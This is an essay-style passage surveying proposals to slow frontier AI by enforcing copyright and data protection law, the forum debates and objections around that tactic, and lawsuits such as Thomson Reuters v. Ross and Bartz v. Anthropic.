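# Using copyright, privacy and other existing law to slow frontier AI

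## The proposal, its origins and the case for it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Some people want this work to slow down because they fear it could end in catastrophe, including human extinction. Most of their proposals would require a new statute, a treaty or an agreement among the companies to pause. A smaller group has suggested starting with existing laws. AI developers copy huge amounts of books, pictures and personal information, and copyright and data protection law restrict such copying, although legislators wrote those laws to address other problems. Enforcing them against a developer may also make frontier AI slower or more expensive to build, and the existing-law tactic is to enforce them for that purpose.

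The people who bring these cases mostly have aims other than slowing AI. Illustrators and novelists want payment or the right to refuse the use of their work. People who complain to a privacy regulator want control over information about themselves. Outsiders see these cases as a way to slow AI, and much of the argument for the tactic is that this difference in aims does little harm.

### How a law could slow a developer

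The simplest mechanism is added cost. Much of a model's training data (text, images and other material) is under copyright, and a developer who copied it without permission needs a defence. In the United States the main one is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it turns the original into something new; the nature of the work; the amount copied; and the harm to the work's market. If the defence fails, the copyright owner can ask for statutory damages, which don't require proof of actual loss. Courts can award from $750 to $150,000 per infringed work, though the upper end applies only to wilful infringement. For 100,000 books, the total would be between $75 million and $15 billion. A developer can avoid this risk by buying licences, but the licences and the lawyers also add to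 its costs.

The law can also take away an input, and here the European rules matter more. A 2019 EU directive contains a text and data mining exception, which allows automated copying for analysis under certain conditions. Commercial users can't rely on it for works whose owners have opted out, so every opt-out reduces the material a company may copy without a licence. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal basis, such as consent. It also lets people ask what data a company holds on them, object to its use or request its deletion.

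A court or regulator can also delay a product or force a company to withdraw it. The most severe remedy is a model deletion order, also known as algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to destroy a model it built on unlawfully obtained data. A blocked launch reduces sales but does not necessarily slow research, since the company can keep training its next model during the legal dispute. Losing data directly affects training if the developer cannot find a substitute.

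### The first proposals, 2022

The idea developed on LessWrong, a web forum where users have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. In June 2022 a user, Pablo Repetto, raised an early variant in *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines*, asking whether someone might slow AI by aggressively enforcing software patents. Repetto thought this neither sufficient nor desirable, but could imagine it as one deterrent among several. A commenter who held some patents doubted it would work, because outsiders can rarely tell which methods a company uses internally.

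On 19 October 2022, a user named ChristianKl raised the idea of using copyright by posting the question "Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed?" ChristianKl reasoned that if faster progress is bad because it leaves less time for safety research, as people who worry about AI often say, then slower progress is worth something. Developers train large language models on a great deal of unlicensed text, so requiring licences would severely reduce the data available and make the models less capable. Some artists already felt that OpenAI had violated their rights by training its image generator, DALL·E 2, on their work, but lawsuits in the United States are expensive. ChristianKl therefore suggested that someone fund the artists, as the investor Peter Thiel had funded plaintiffs against the media company Gawker. A well-funded suit would be more likely to set a precedent that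 training data needs a licence.

The Gawker case shows how such an arrangement works. Thiel had an old grievance against the company and secretly paid for a privacy suit by the wrestler Hulk Hogan, whose win in 2016 drove Gawker into bankruptcy. The court only had to decide whether Gawker had wronged Hogan, so Thiel's reasons for paying were irrelevant to the legal claim.

Commenters disagreed about whether fair use would defeat the artists. One argued that the uncertainty was a reason to spend money, because if the Supreme Court could decide either way, a stronger legal argument might sway it. Another reasoned that even if training a model on a book was fair use, downloading a pirated copy could still be an infringement. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to have been trained in large part on pirated books.

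Two months later, *How promising are legal avenues to restrict AI training data?* (thehalliard, 2022) raised much the same question. thehalliard, a newcomer to the subject, imagined a new law that would require anyone scraping the internet to leave out the data of people who had refused consent. Even if few people refused, excluding their data or removing it afterwards could be costly, and this "could at least buy time". An answer in the LessWrong thread suggested a route that needs no new legislation. Europeans whose names an AI system knows could use the GDPR to ask what data the company stores on them, and then ask for its deletion.

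### Grace's premise about obstruction

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), published on 22 December 2022, is the best-known general argument for slowing AI. Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed the option almost without thinking about it. She listed eleven forms that slowing down could take, including persuading researchers and funders to stop, making risky work disreputable, agreeing on precautions in advance, publishing less, and reducing the supply of computing power by regulating production and trade. The list does not include copyright or privacy law. The essay provides premises for using existing law to slow AI, but it does not propose that tactic.

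The most important premise appears under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment", where Grace answers the worry that regulators know too little about advanced AI to write good rules for it. She replies that ignorant rules still slow things down, usually by accident. Speeding up a particular activity may require understanding it, but obstructing it takes little understanding because there are many more ways for a thing to work badly than to work well. If this is right, it does not matter that a copyright judge has no view on the dangers of AI. However, Grace only tentatively expected this to hold, and her argument is about slowing a broad area of activity. The most dangerous part of the field may not slow down more than the rest.

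One of Grace's examples comes from data protection law. When she surveyed machine learning researchers, EU rules, as far as she could tell, required her to promise that she would delete a respondent's data on request from anywhere it might have gone. She estimated that dealing with this and with ethical review requirements added maybe more than half of the project's effort. She acknowledged that she might have misunderstood the rules, but such a misunderstanding takes up just as much time. The anecdote is weak evidence about frontier AI because it describes a small research team without a legal department and doesn't separate the effects of privacy law from those of ethical review.

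Two further points in the essay support the tactic. Grace criticised the habit of treating any obstacle as worthless unless it stops AI development completely. She argued that economic incentives are finite, so a finite cost can make a difference. Even a year's delay might be valuable, because safety research continues in the meantime and public opinion and international politics can change. She also objected to careless talk about what "we" should do. If the AI safety community (the researchers and campaigners who work on catastrophic risk) hesitates to antagonise AI companies, many people outside it also have a stake and could act instead.

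A commenter on the essay suggested that those people might be found in the movements for privacy, digital democracy and inclusion, which already opposed the direction of AI development and needed no argument about extinction. A stronger suggestion followed, that campaigners for privacy and data ownership would push for a ban on training models on any human-generated data if they took their own claims seriously. Others doubted that such movements would ask for the restrictions that matter to extinction risk. A commenter who had campaigned for online privacy in the 1990s and had followed the field since described a mixed record. The campaigners had not stopped large companies and governments from gathering everybody's data, but had done better at limiting how it may be used, and the commenter counted the GDPR among the results.

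For a while, even people who wanted a slowdown gave the idea little attention. *Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists several dozen pieces of research that might inform the subject, on topics such as chips, standards, audits, whistleblowing and arms races, but none on copyright or privacy lawsuits. The closest is a paper on using intellectual property for AI governance.

### Ellen's plan

Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the training programme AI Safety Camp, published the fullest statement of the tactic on 22 September 2023. It was a short plan titled "We are not alone", posted during the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate 2023*, a week of posts on whether to pause AI development. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Ellen had drafted the plan for a funder and left out the project details.

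The proposal starts from the claim that AI companies were already breaking copyright law, personal data rules and laws against sharing images of child abuse by scraping books, art and photographs without consent, credit or payment. Ellen called this data laundering. New AI laws might or might not pass in a year or two. Existing laws could already be enforced, but the artists and writers who wanted to enforce them were short of money, so the proposal was that people concerned about AI safety should fund them.

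Ellen wanted to begin in Europe. By the plan's count, American creatives had already filed six class actions, and a prediction market gave a 24 percent chance that copyright law would make generative AI trained on crawled art illegal in the United States in 2027. Ellen knew of no suit in the EU and considered the case stronger there. The plan overstates that case when it says that commercial text and data mining of this sort is illegal in the EU. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information* gives the more usual reading, that the legislator deliberately made training on copyrighted material lawful under certain circumstances, with the opt-out as a safeguard. Ellen relied on a limit that the 2019 directive took over from a 2001 directive, under which no exception may conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or prejudice the legitimate interests of its owner.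 An artist could argue that a model which floods the market with imitations does both, but a court would have to accept that argument.

Ellen also wanted to prepare slowly. An American suit over the image generator Stable Diffusion had contained technical mistakes, such as describing the model's outputs as mosaics. In the United States, a dismissal can become a precedent against later plaintiffs. Courts in the EU's civil law countries do not set binding precedents in that way, although their judges do consider earlier decisions.

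If the copyright case went well, it was to serve as a template for suits under other laws. Employment and whistleblowing law could protect the underpaid workers who label data, and staff whom a company had misled. Tort law, product safety law and the rules on false advertising could address harmful uses. Environmental law could apply to the data centres. The plan covers four things a developer needs: data, labour, permitted uses and computing power. Much of it is only loosely connected to the danger Ellen's readers had in mind. A developer can train a dangerous model in a data centre that complies with every environmental rule, so an environmental suit would help a slowdown advocate only through the cost and delay it caused.

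### The reasons for it

Ellen's first reason was that lawsuits are faster than treaties. A commenter who wanted a worldwide moratorium objected that lawsuits drag on for years. Ellen answered that governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, even though citizens could see pictures of the bombs. A lawsuit has few parties and follows an established procedure, and many lawsuits can run at the same time.

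Ellen then turned to lobbying, arguing that laws based on risk assessments tend to give companies a large part in deciding what counts as a risk and who measures it. OpenAI had lobbied against an EU classification of its GPT models as high-risk, and Anthropic had adopted a policy under which it judged for itself whether its models were too dangerous. In court, by contrast, "the most AI companies can do is try not to lose the case". A court also asks whether a particular defendant did particular damage, which keeps the dispute away from broad ideological quarrels. The argument is stronger in the short run, because a company that loses in court can still lobby the legislature to change the law.

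The proposal was also meant to ease a public quarrel between researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination and exploitation, and researchers in AI safety, who study catastrophic risk. The ethics researchers already supported the artists but lacked funds, and they resented the money available to the safety researchers. Ellen thought that a grant to the artists without conditions would reduce the conflict. The two camps could disagree about extinction and still want the same thing for the moment. Ellen reported from conversations with artists that they want developers to ask for consent before training on their work, and that money alone would not satisfy them. This claim is important to the argument because a plaintiff who will settle for a licence fee adds to a developer's costs, whereas one who insists on refusing deprives the developer of the data.

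Ellen looked to the climate movement for a precedent. While the US Congress argued about climate change, the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, sued over one coal plant after another on whatever violations it could find. According to Ellen, this held back the expansion of coal even under the first Trump administration. The suits served a general purpose, though each was brought on local, technical grounds.

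A commenter on the plan reversed the comparison. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a new coal plant because of its carbon emissions. The developer has skipped some planning permissions, and furious neighbours are protesting and suing because the plant will spoil their view. Moving the plant elsewhere would satisfy the neighbours but not the group. The commenter thought the group would still be insane to withhold support. The suits use up the project's money and time and damage its reputation, new sites are hard to find, and the company may give up altogether. Most of the work falls to people who would never have joined a climate campaign. In the same way, a duty to respect artists' rights might slow every AI company at once, with broader support than a pause has.

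The comparison is strongest where sites are scarce. A coal plant blocked in one valley may have nowhere else to go, and the tactic needs training data to be scarce in a similar sense. Similar obstruction plainly works in housing. Clare (2023) remarked in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* that opponents of new building rarely present themselves as opponents. They ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and harmless to birds, and if no developer can meet all the demands, no homes get built.

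### Current law and new law after the New York Times suit

In late December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement, and the forums took up the subject again. On 27 December Mikhail Samin, who had read most of the complaint, posted an assessment on LessWrong that sorted the newspaper's claims by what copyright protects. Samin thought that ChatGPT clearly infringes copyright when it reproduces an article almost word for word, and that the companies should pay everyone whose work their models repeat. When ChatGPT summarises an article, it may use only the facts, which nobody owns. When it invents a story and attributes it to the newspaper, the harm is real but falls outside copyright. Samin also separated the question of whether the law forbids training on copyrighted material from whether it should, which others had treated as one. Samin thought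 current American law was unclear and that courts should not read it as forbidding such training, but that lawmakers should change it to do so.

A supporter in the comments gave two reasons for such a change. Creators could set their own prices, which would spread some of the profits of AI among the people whose work made it possible, somewhat as a robot tax would. A smaller supply of training data could also slow AI development and leave more time for safety work. The commenter thought OpenAI's opposition to restrictions was to be expected of a company seeking profit, but found it more surprising that employees who worried about extinction agreed. The commenter suggested that these employees may have adopted their employer's view without examining it.

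This is a case for legislation, and it gives up the main attraction of Ellen's plan, that nobody would have to wait for a legislature. If Samin read American law correctly, existing copyright law could penalize copied outputs, and perhaps pirated inputs, but would not restrict the core of training. In the United States, whether the tactic can deprive developers of data or only raise their costs depends largely on how the courts answer the question Samin left open.

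### Strict enforcement for the sake of reform

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel also wants copyright law applied strictly to AI, but for different reasons. Sobel posted the essay *Copyright Accelerationism* in December 2023, and Christopher Buccafusco reviewed it in June 2025 in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. Sobel says most copyright scholars defend AI training as fair use out of habit, after years of resisting the claims of Disney and the record companies. Sobel expects a fair use victory to benefit only AI, because a court that let OpenAI copy songs for learning would not let a person download a Beatles album to learn songwriting.

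Sobel therefore proposes insisting on copyright at its harshest, with its low threshold of originality, very long terms and narrow exceptions, until AI becomes unworkable under it. Investors in AI would then have to seek reform, and Sobel argues that scholars should refuse any exemption that covers AI alone. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs several AI companies, has warned that copyright liability would upset a decade of investment. Sobel asks in response what Andreessen would do to save that investment. In the essay, Sobel takes no position on AI itself and seeks equal treatment for human and machine readers. Buccafusco notes in Jotwell that Sobel says little about which reforms would achieve this or how the pressure would produce them.

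Sobel and Ellen could support the same lawsuit but want opposite outcomes. Ellen wants the restrictions to last and spread, while Sobel wants them to hurt the industry until it gets the law changed, which would end any slowdown. If Sobel is right about how investors respond, a court victory would prompt the lobbying that Ellen hoped to avoid.

### From plan to practice

In October 2024, thirteen months after the plan, Ellen gave donors a list of organisations that restrict AI companies in *Remmelt's Quick takes* (Ellen, 2024). Groups with "Pause" or "Stop" in their names were holding protests, lobbying, and blockading OpenAI. Foxglove, a legal non-profit, campaigned against the growth of large technology companies, and two associations lobbied in the EU against data scraping. Ellen was still working on funding for European lawyers to bring "some high-profile lawsuits" and consult with the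 EU's AI Office.

Meanwhile, Ellen tracked lawsuits that other people had brought. Posts on LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* page, which also carries essays on extinction, listed fifteen lawsuits against OpenAI in March 2024, reported a suit by authors against Anthropic that August, and mapped forty American copyright cases in March 2025. By Ellen's later piece, *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?*, existing law had become a first step towards much broader restrictions, which no legislature has passed. The piece proposes that no machine take in data from people, or from the spaces they are in, without their express consent, and that no machine learn more than one job.

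The broad alliance that the plan depends on has been slow to form. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers writing reports on the singularity.

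## Objections to the tactic and the replies

Many critics of the tactic fear advanced AI themselves and object only to using existing law to slow it. They raised their objections mostly in forum comments under ChristianKl's question, Grace's essay and Ellen's plan. Legal writers who do not share that fear have added objections about copyright itself.

### Honesty

Under ChristianKl's question, a commenter wrote that anyone who wants to ban large language models should push for a ban directly, and that banning them indirectly "is evil". On this view, a funder who uses copyright to delay a technology asks the court for one thing while wanting another. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Matthew Barnett (2022) made a milder objection. Barnett did not mind people telling the artists that they also wanted to delay AI, but for other reasons. Barnett worried about people adopting the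 artists' own policies because these might delay AI, and called this possibly "mildly dishonest".

One reply is that the law is being broken and that, as in the Gawker case, a claim is no less sound because of who pays the lawyers. This defends the plaintiff, but a funder can still mislead the public about why they are paying. The remedy is to declare the motive, as Ellen did. The title of the Manifund fundraising page, *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, states the aim, though Ellen intentionally left some details out of the text.

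A LessWrong user who later reviewed Grace's essay thought alliances with other opponents of AI were probably a good idea, but found it hard to be in one without absorbing the allies' beliefs, a problem that openness doesn't help with. The reviewer objected that anyone who accepts complaints about copyright, lost jobs and disinformation should also oppose a large part of technological progress.

### Harm to readers, researchers and small creators

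*Copyright & AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, starts from the US Constitution, which allows copyright only in order to promote "the Progress of Science and useful Arts". On that basis, it argues that the test is whether science and art would advance faster if developers had to pay, say, a dollar for every token (a word or piece of a word) in their training data, not whether artists lose commissions. The essay concludes that generative models mostly promote progress. Newspapers are the main exception, because a chatbot that fetches and summarises today's paper could replace a subscription, reducing the money for reporting.

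The tactic does badly on this test because its supporters want AI to advance more slowly. They can answer that a technology which may kill everyone is not progress. They can also point out that the test is American, and the essay acknowledges that other copyright systems have further purposes, such as protecting authors' moral rights. Ellen wanted to begin in Europe.

Other critics doubt that creators would gain much. Techdirt's *Stop Rushing To Copyright As A Tool* predicts that if Congress changes copyright law, it will favour studios, record labels and publishers, as it always has. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) uses the example of Stability AI, the maker of Stable Diffusion, which investors valued at about $1 billion and whose model learned from more than two billion images. If the company's entire value went to the artists, they would receive a one-time payment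 of about 50 cents per image. Carrier and Slater also expect copyright holders to neglect uses that bring in little revenue, including models for biomedical research and models trained for studying AI itself. Safety researchers could therefore lose access to data too.

These arguments apply most strongly to making copyright stricter, whereas the tactic is only to enforce existing law. In the United States the difference is smaller than it looks, because a precedent that narrows fair use for AI might also narrow it for search engines, book digitisation and plagiarism detection, which courts have permitted as fair use.

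### Barnett's case against blocking data

Barnett objected mainly on practical grounds. In December 2022 digital artists were protesting against AI art on the portfolio site ArtStation, and some were reportedly trying to hire a lobbyist to seek stricter copyright rules. Barnett called them neo-luddites, after the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. Barnett had heard friends say that it was worth joining the artists to slow AI down.

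One objection is that AI depends on several inputs, chiefly computing power, data and better algorithms, and a rule that blocks one of them doesn't stop work on the others. Copyright rules block data, a target the artists chose for their own reasons, so it would be a coincidence if it were also the best target for preventing extinction. Blocking one input can also create an overhang, meaning unused potential that builds up while the block lasts. If developers regained free access to data after years of improvement in chips and algorithms, AI might suddenly become much more capable, leaving little time to prepare.

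Barnett put more weight on how a restriction changes the kind of AI people build. A shortage of data will produce different systems from a shortage of computing power, and some kinds are easier to align (to make reliably do what people want). A commenter under ChristianKl's question had given the example of language models, which learn by predicting huge amounts of human text, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error and need much less copyrighted material. A shortage of text might push developers towards reinforcement learning agents, which seemed more dangerous to the commenter. Another user expected the first very powerful systems to combine the two methods. Developers now combine them, which weakens the example, although a shortage of text could still shift effort towards trial and error.

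Barnett also feared that bad rules would be hard to replace once a regulatory system had grown up around them. Such rules might even make alignment harder. If Congress allowed commercial models to learn only from freely licensed or public domain material, a model might talk like somebody from more than 95 years ago. Researchers can now generally get the particular data they need to align a model unless it is private, but under such a law they might no longer be able to.

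Barnett made one exception, for the case where very powerful AI was less than five years away. Helping vaguely friendly groups to pass poor rules would then be "desperate, but sensible". With more time, Barnett thought it would be better to wait and ask openly for regulation to prevent extinction. Four of those five years have passed, so anyone who expects such AI by the end of 2027 can accept most of Barnett's argument and still support the tactic.

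Several replies concern the data that alignment needs. Quintin Pope agreed with Barnett, arguing that language models pick up human values mainly by imitating human writing, and that a narrower range of writers would pass on fewer of those values. Jsevillamol, another commenter, thought the useful data was things like scores and direct feedback, which are mostly not public, so copyright would hardly matter. Lauro Langosco argued that a strong restriction on data would clearly slow AI down, but that its effects on alignment were more speculative and probably weaker. The commenter scasper considered an overhaul of copyright law unlikely and asked for a concrete story, missing from Barnett's post, of how such a law would hurt alignment researchers more than everyone else.

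Jsevillamol also raised the possibility that easier copyright enforcement might give developers better training data, which should worry supporters of the tactic more. Hardly anyone was trying to sell carefully curated training data, because copyright in it was very hard to enforce. If enforcement became easier, companies might invest in large, well-made datasets.

How much data developers would lose depends on the rule. Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert (2025), in *AI needs better data than the law allows*, examined LAION-5B, a public collection of nearly six billion images. Fewer than 0.01 percent of the images, or under 600,000, were clearly licensed for unrestricted use. Selecting images by licence also introduced severe bias, while letting creators opt out distorted the data less. Barnett's scenario is therefore realistic if developers need permission in advance, as many of the artists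 wanted, but much less realistic under the EU's opt-out rule.

### Three thresholds

In a comment on Barnett's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, set out when a limit on resources helps and when it does harm. Kosoy thinks that current algorithms lack some key ingredients of general intelligence but might acquire them by brute force, much as evolution, which is not intelligent, produced intelligent humans. An AI made in this way would probably have goals of its own, whatever its developers trained it to do. Kosoy therefore distinguishes three amounts of resources, or "frontiers":

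- the amount needed to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world, by brute force with something like current methods;
- the amount needed if developers have all the key algorithms but make no attempt at alignment;
- the amount needed to build aligned transformative AI.

Unaligned AI with good algorithms needs the smallest amount, because good algorithms need less than brute force and alignment can only add to the amount. Kosoy guesses that brute force needs the most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unaligned AI with good algorithms takes 10 units, aligned AI 30, and brute force 100.

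| Limit on resources | What developers can build | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 120 units | All three kinds | Brute force remains possible |
| 60 units | Aligned or unaligned AI with good algorithms | Rules out brute force and leaves room for alignment |
| 20 units | Only unaligned AI with good algorithms | Makes alignment infeasible |
| 5 units | No transformative AI | Buys time |

The best limit lies between 30 and 100. A limit of 5 is also useful while it lasts, but if regulators relax it gradually, developers will reach the 10 units that unaligned transformative AI needs before the 30 that aligned AI needs, and for a while they will be able to build only the unaligned kind. If aligned AI needs more than brute force does, for example 150 units, any limit that stops brute force also stops aligned AI. Kosoy saw reasons for both orderings. Safeguards may add a lot of overhead, but a solid theory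 of alignment should also make AI more capable for the same resources. Kosoy called the conclusion uncertain, but thought most restrictions on data and computing power might very well do more good than harm.

Copyright raises two further difficulties. First, nobody knows the three amounts, and a judge applying the fair use factors is not trying to hit a target between them. Second, Kosoy also notes that data and computing power are separate resources. A developer who loses data may be able to make up for it with more computing power. In that case, a limit on data alone would make the brute-force route more expensive but leave it open.

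### What privacy campaigners would ask for

The suggestion that privacy and digital democracy movements could help restrain AI met a similar objection about targets in the comments on Grace's essay. A sceptic argued that a movement which thinks extinction from AI is nonsense will demand more rules like the GDPR, not a ban on using $10 billion of chips for a model instead of $10 million, because limiting a model's size would not fix privacy violations. Such a movement might even oppose measures against a disaster it doesn't believe in, which the sceptic said already happened sometimes.

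The commenter who had made the suggestion replied that this description fitted none of the movements they were in touch with. The sceptic granted that some of the movements' leaders disliked ever larger models, but did not think this was a core concern. If those leaders had to choose, the sceptic thought, they would spend their influence on a feasible measure against a harm they believed in. Companies could get round even a ban on training with published human data by using AI-generated data or data that users hand over under a website's terms of service. The sceptic preferred to convince scientists and officials that the danger is real, because that would bring a far larger response than any privacy rule.

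Another participant also doubted the effects of limits on size, and guessed that a ban on training runs above $10 million would bring general AI slightly closer by turning researchers towards better algorithms. The sceptic's argument is persuasive about what campaigners will ask for. It matters less for a tactic that relies on side effects, provided that data rules are expensive enough to slow the largest developers.

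### Foreign rivals

Chris Leong, commenting on Barnett's post, worried that copyright restrictions would slow responsible projects in the West while less responsible ones continued in countries where Western campaigners have little influence. A commenter under ChristianKl's question said that American groups might move abroad.

Grace answers that people call this a race without working out the incentives. She describes a game in which each of two players can build a weapon or pass. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the other player does. She then adds a chance that any building destroys everything, in which case each player loses ten units. If that chance is 50 percent, a player who builds alone loses one unit on average, and nobody loses anything if both pass. If the other player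 builds, a player loses six units on average by building and ten by passing. Each player therefore does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, building is always better when the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and always worse above 90 percent.

Grace acknowledges that the payoffs are made up, but they are enough to show that racing is not obviously right. They give the tactic less support, because in the middle range passing is wise only if the rival also passes. Grace therefore recommends talking to the rival, whereas an American copyright judgment slows American developers without any promise from Chinese developers to slow down too. Grace also observes that countries with different cultures have become cautious about the same technologies, such as human cloning, without an explicit agreement. That might happen with AI, but a shared fear of the technology is more likely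 to cause it than a dispute over book royalties.

The objection also depends on how close the rivals are, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) also described China as closing the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent in October.

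Recent reports, however, suggest that Chinese models are falling behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they might fall up to nine months behind. In December, Qi Ruifeng (2026) cited in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with a score of 47. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of the change comes from the test, which the firm had made harder in late October. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. Qi thinks that the new tasks, which include real software engineering and scientific research, exposed a difference that older tests had missed.

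If the American lead is about nine months, a delay of a few months would shrink it without reversing it, while a delay of two years could hand the lead to China. The effect also depends on why China is behind. Ahmed attributes China's trouble to export controls on chips and to a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. As long as Chinese developers learn from American models, slowing American developers slows them too, but this effect weakens as the crackdown succeeds.

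### Rich incumbents

A data rule may also have little effect on the companies it is most important to slow. Carrier and Slater argue that compulsory licences would protect the largest technology companies from competition. There is no complete register of copyright owners, most books still in copyright are out of print, and the rights to each Reddit comment belong to whoever wrote it, so only a rich company can afford to work out whose permission it needs. Google and Meta also need fewer licences, because their terms of service let them train on what users post, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram each have over a billion users. Google has already scanned 40 million books, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

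Slowdown advocates could answer that a few large companies are easier to watch and regulate than many small ones. But that is an argument for industry concentration, and most of the artists and privacy campaigners in the alliance would reject it. Advocates who make it also concede that the legal costs fall mainly on companies behind the frontier.

### Slow courts, lost cases and settlements

A supporter of a worldwide moratorium told Ellen that OpenAI could probably drag out its appeals until after AI beyond human control had arrived, and offered to donate if any case was likely to finish within six to twelve months. Ellen compared lawsuits with nuclear diplomacy, which took decades. This shows that treaties can be even slower, but not that lawsuits are fast enough. Two years later, Carrier and Slater counted more than 50 copyright cases against AI developers still pending in American courts.

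Some of Ellen's other legal routes also have a timing problem. Laws that impose liability after a harm are poorly suited to an AI that becomes dangerous abruptly, perhaps during development. Ellen accepted this objection for people who find that scenario likely, but does not expect AI to become dangerous that way.

Losing a case can also hurt the tactic more than never bringing one. A commenter on the plan argued that when Lina Khan was head of the US Federal Trade Commission, its failed lawsuits against technology companies set precedents that weakened the agency. Ellen agreed, and this risk was one reason for the plan's careful preparation and its preference for Europe. But nobody can hold all plaintiffs to that approach, since any author with a lawyer can file a weak case first.

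Another objection is that winning royalties for creators, or a basic income for people who lose work to AI, might satisfy most of the people who are suing and campaigning but would not reduce the risk of extinction. Ellen thought a basic income was unrealistic because AI companies lobby and avoid taxes, and repeated that creators want to be asked for consent. But lawsuits often end in settlements, and a plaintiff who began by demanding consent may accept money if the company offers enough.

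### Sympathetic staff at the labs

Some people inside AI companies worry about catastrophe and can press for caution there. A commenter on Ellen's plan feared that "nuisance lawsuits" would turn these insiders against outside campaigners and convince them that the campaigners were acting in bad faith. The commenter accepted protests and calls for a government moratorium, but thought lawsuits would probably be only a minor nuisance to the companies and so not worth the damage. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had helped the labs grow, and that animal welfare campaigners get results by publicising a company's failings while negotiating binding commitments with it. The commenter agreed that the friendly approach had not worked on its own and wanted to combine it with outside pressure.

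Grace objects to calling such pressure "defection", a game theory term for betraying a partner. Grace argues that many AI researchers take the risk from AI seriously, and that none of them has a moral right to endanger the world. Campaigners who fear retaliation from the labs should, in Grace's view, say so without implying that they have a duty to the labs to stay quiet. This answers the moral objection but not the practical one, since insiders who feel attacked, fairly or not, may stop listening. That is more likely when a safety organisation pays for the case than when the plaintiffs are novelists with no link to AI safety.

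### Where the two sides part

Part of this dispute is about values, which lawsuits will not settle. The rest depends on four questions of fact. Do legal costs slow developers, or do developers pay and continue at the same speed? Who bears the costs, the companies at the frontier or their smaller competitors and academic researchers? Do the costs affect the dangerous kinds of AI, or mainly products such as image generators? And will they persist once companies that lose in court ask governments to change the law?

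## What copyright lawsuits have cost AI developers

A copyright suit has helped put at least one AI developer out of business, a small company called Ross Intelligence. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a search engine for lawyers. It answered questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not protected by copyright. To teach the system which passages answered which questions, Ross hired a contractor, whose staff wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The staff based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its database, Westlaw.

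Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020. Ross shut down its platform the next year and blamed the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). No court had yet decided whether Ross had done anything wrong. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use to a jury in 2023, but in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025) he revised that opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters, partly because the copying could harm a potential market for AI training data. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, agreed with the result on 29 September 2026.

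In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found Thomson Reuters's headnotes original enough for copyright because they showed a creative spark. Ross had used them for nearly the same purpose as Thomson Reuters and wanted to compete directly. It ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Ross's best argument was that its users never saw a headnote, because the copying took place only in training. The court treated training as an intermediate step towards a rival service. It called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

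It is unclear how much of this reasoning applies to frontier AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. Copyright lawyers nevertheless expect other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes the rightsholders' case on the website of the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. Chatbot developers can answer that Ross copied Westlaw's material to build a tool with the same purpose as Westlaw, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of uses that no single book or article has. That answer is weaker against newspapers, since people also use chatbots to get the news.

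The case shows that litigation can stop a developer without a judgment, but it is a poor model for advocates of a slowdown. Thomson Reuters was protecting Westlaw and had trained its own AI search function on the same headnotes. Its suit removed a small competitor, much as critics of the tactic would expect, and had no obvious effect on frontier AI.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is a better test because the defendant was building frontier models. Three authors sued in August 2024 over Anthropic's use of pirated books to train its chatbot, Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup in San Francisco ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that saving more than 7 million pirated copies in a "central library", which Anthropic would not necessarily use for training, was not.

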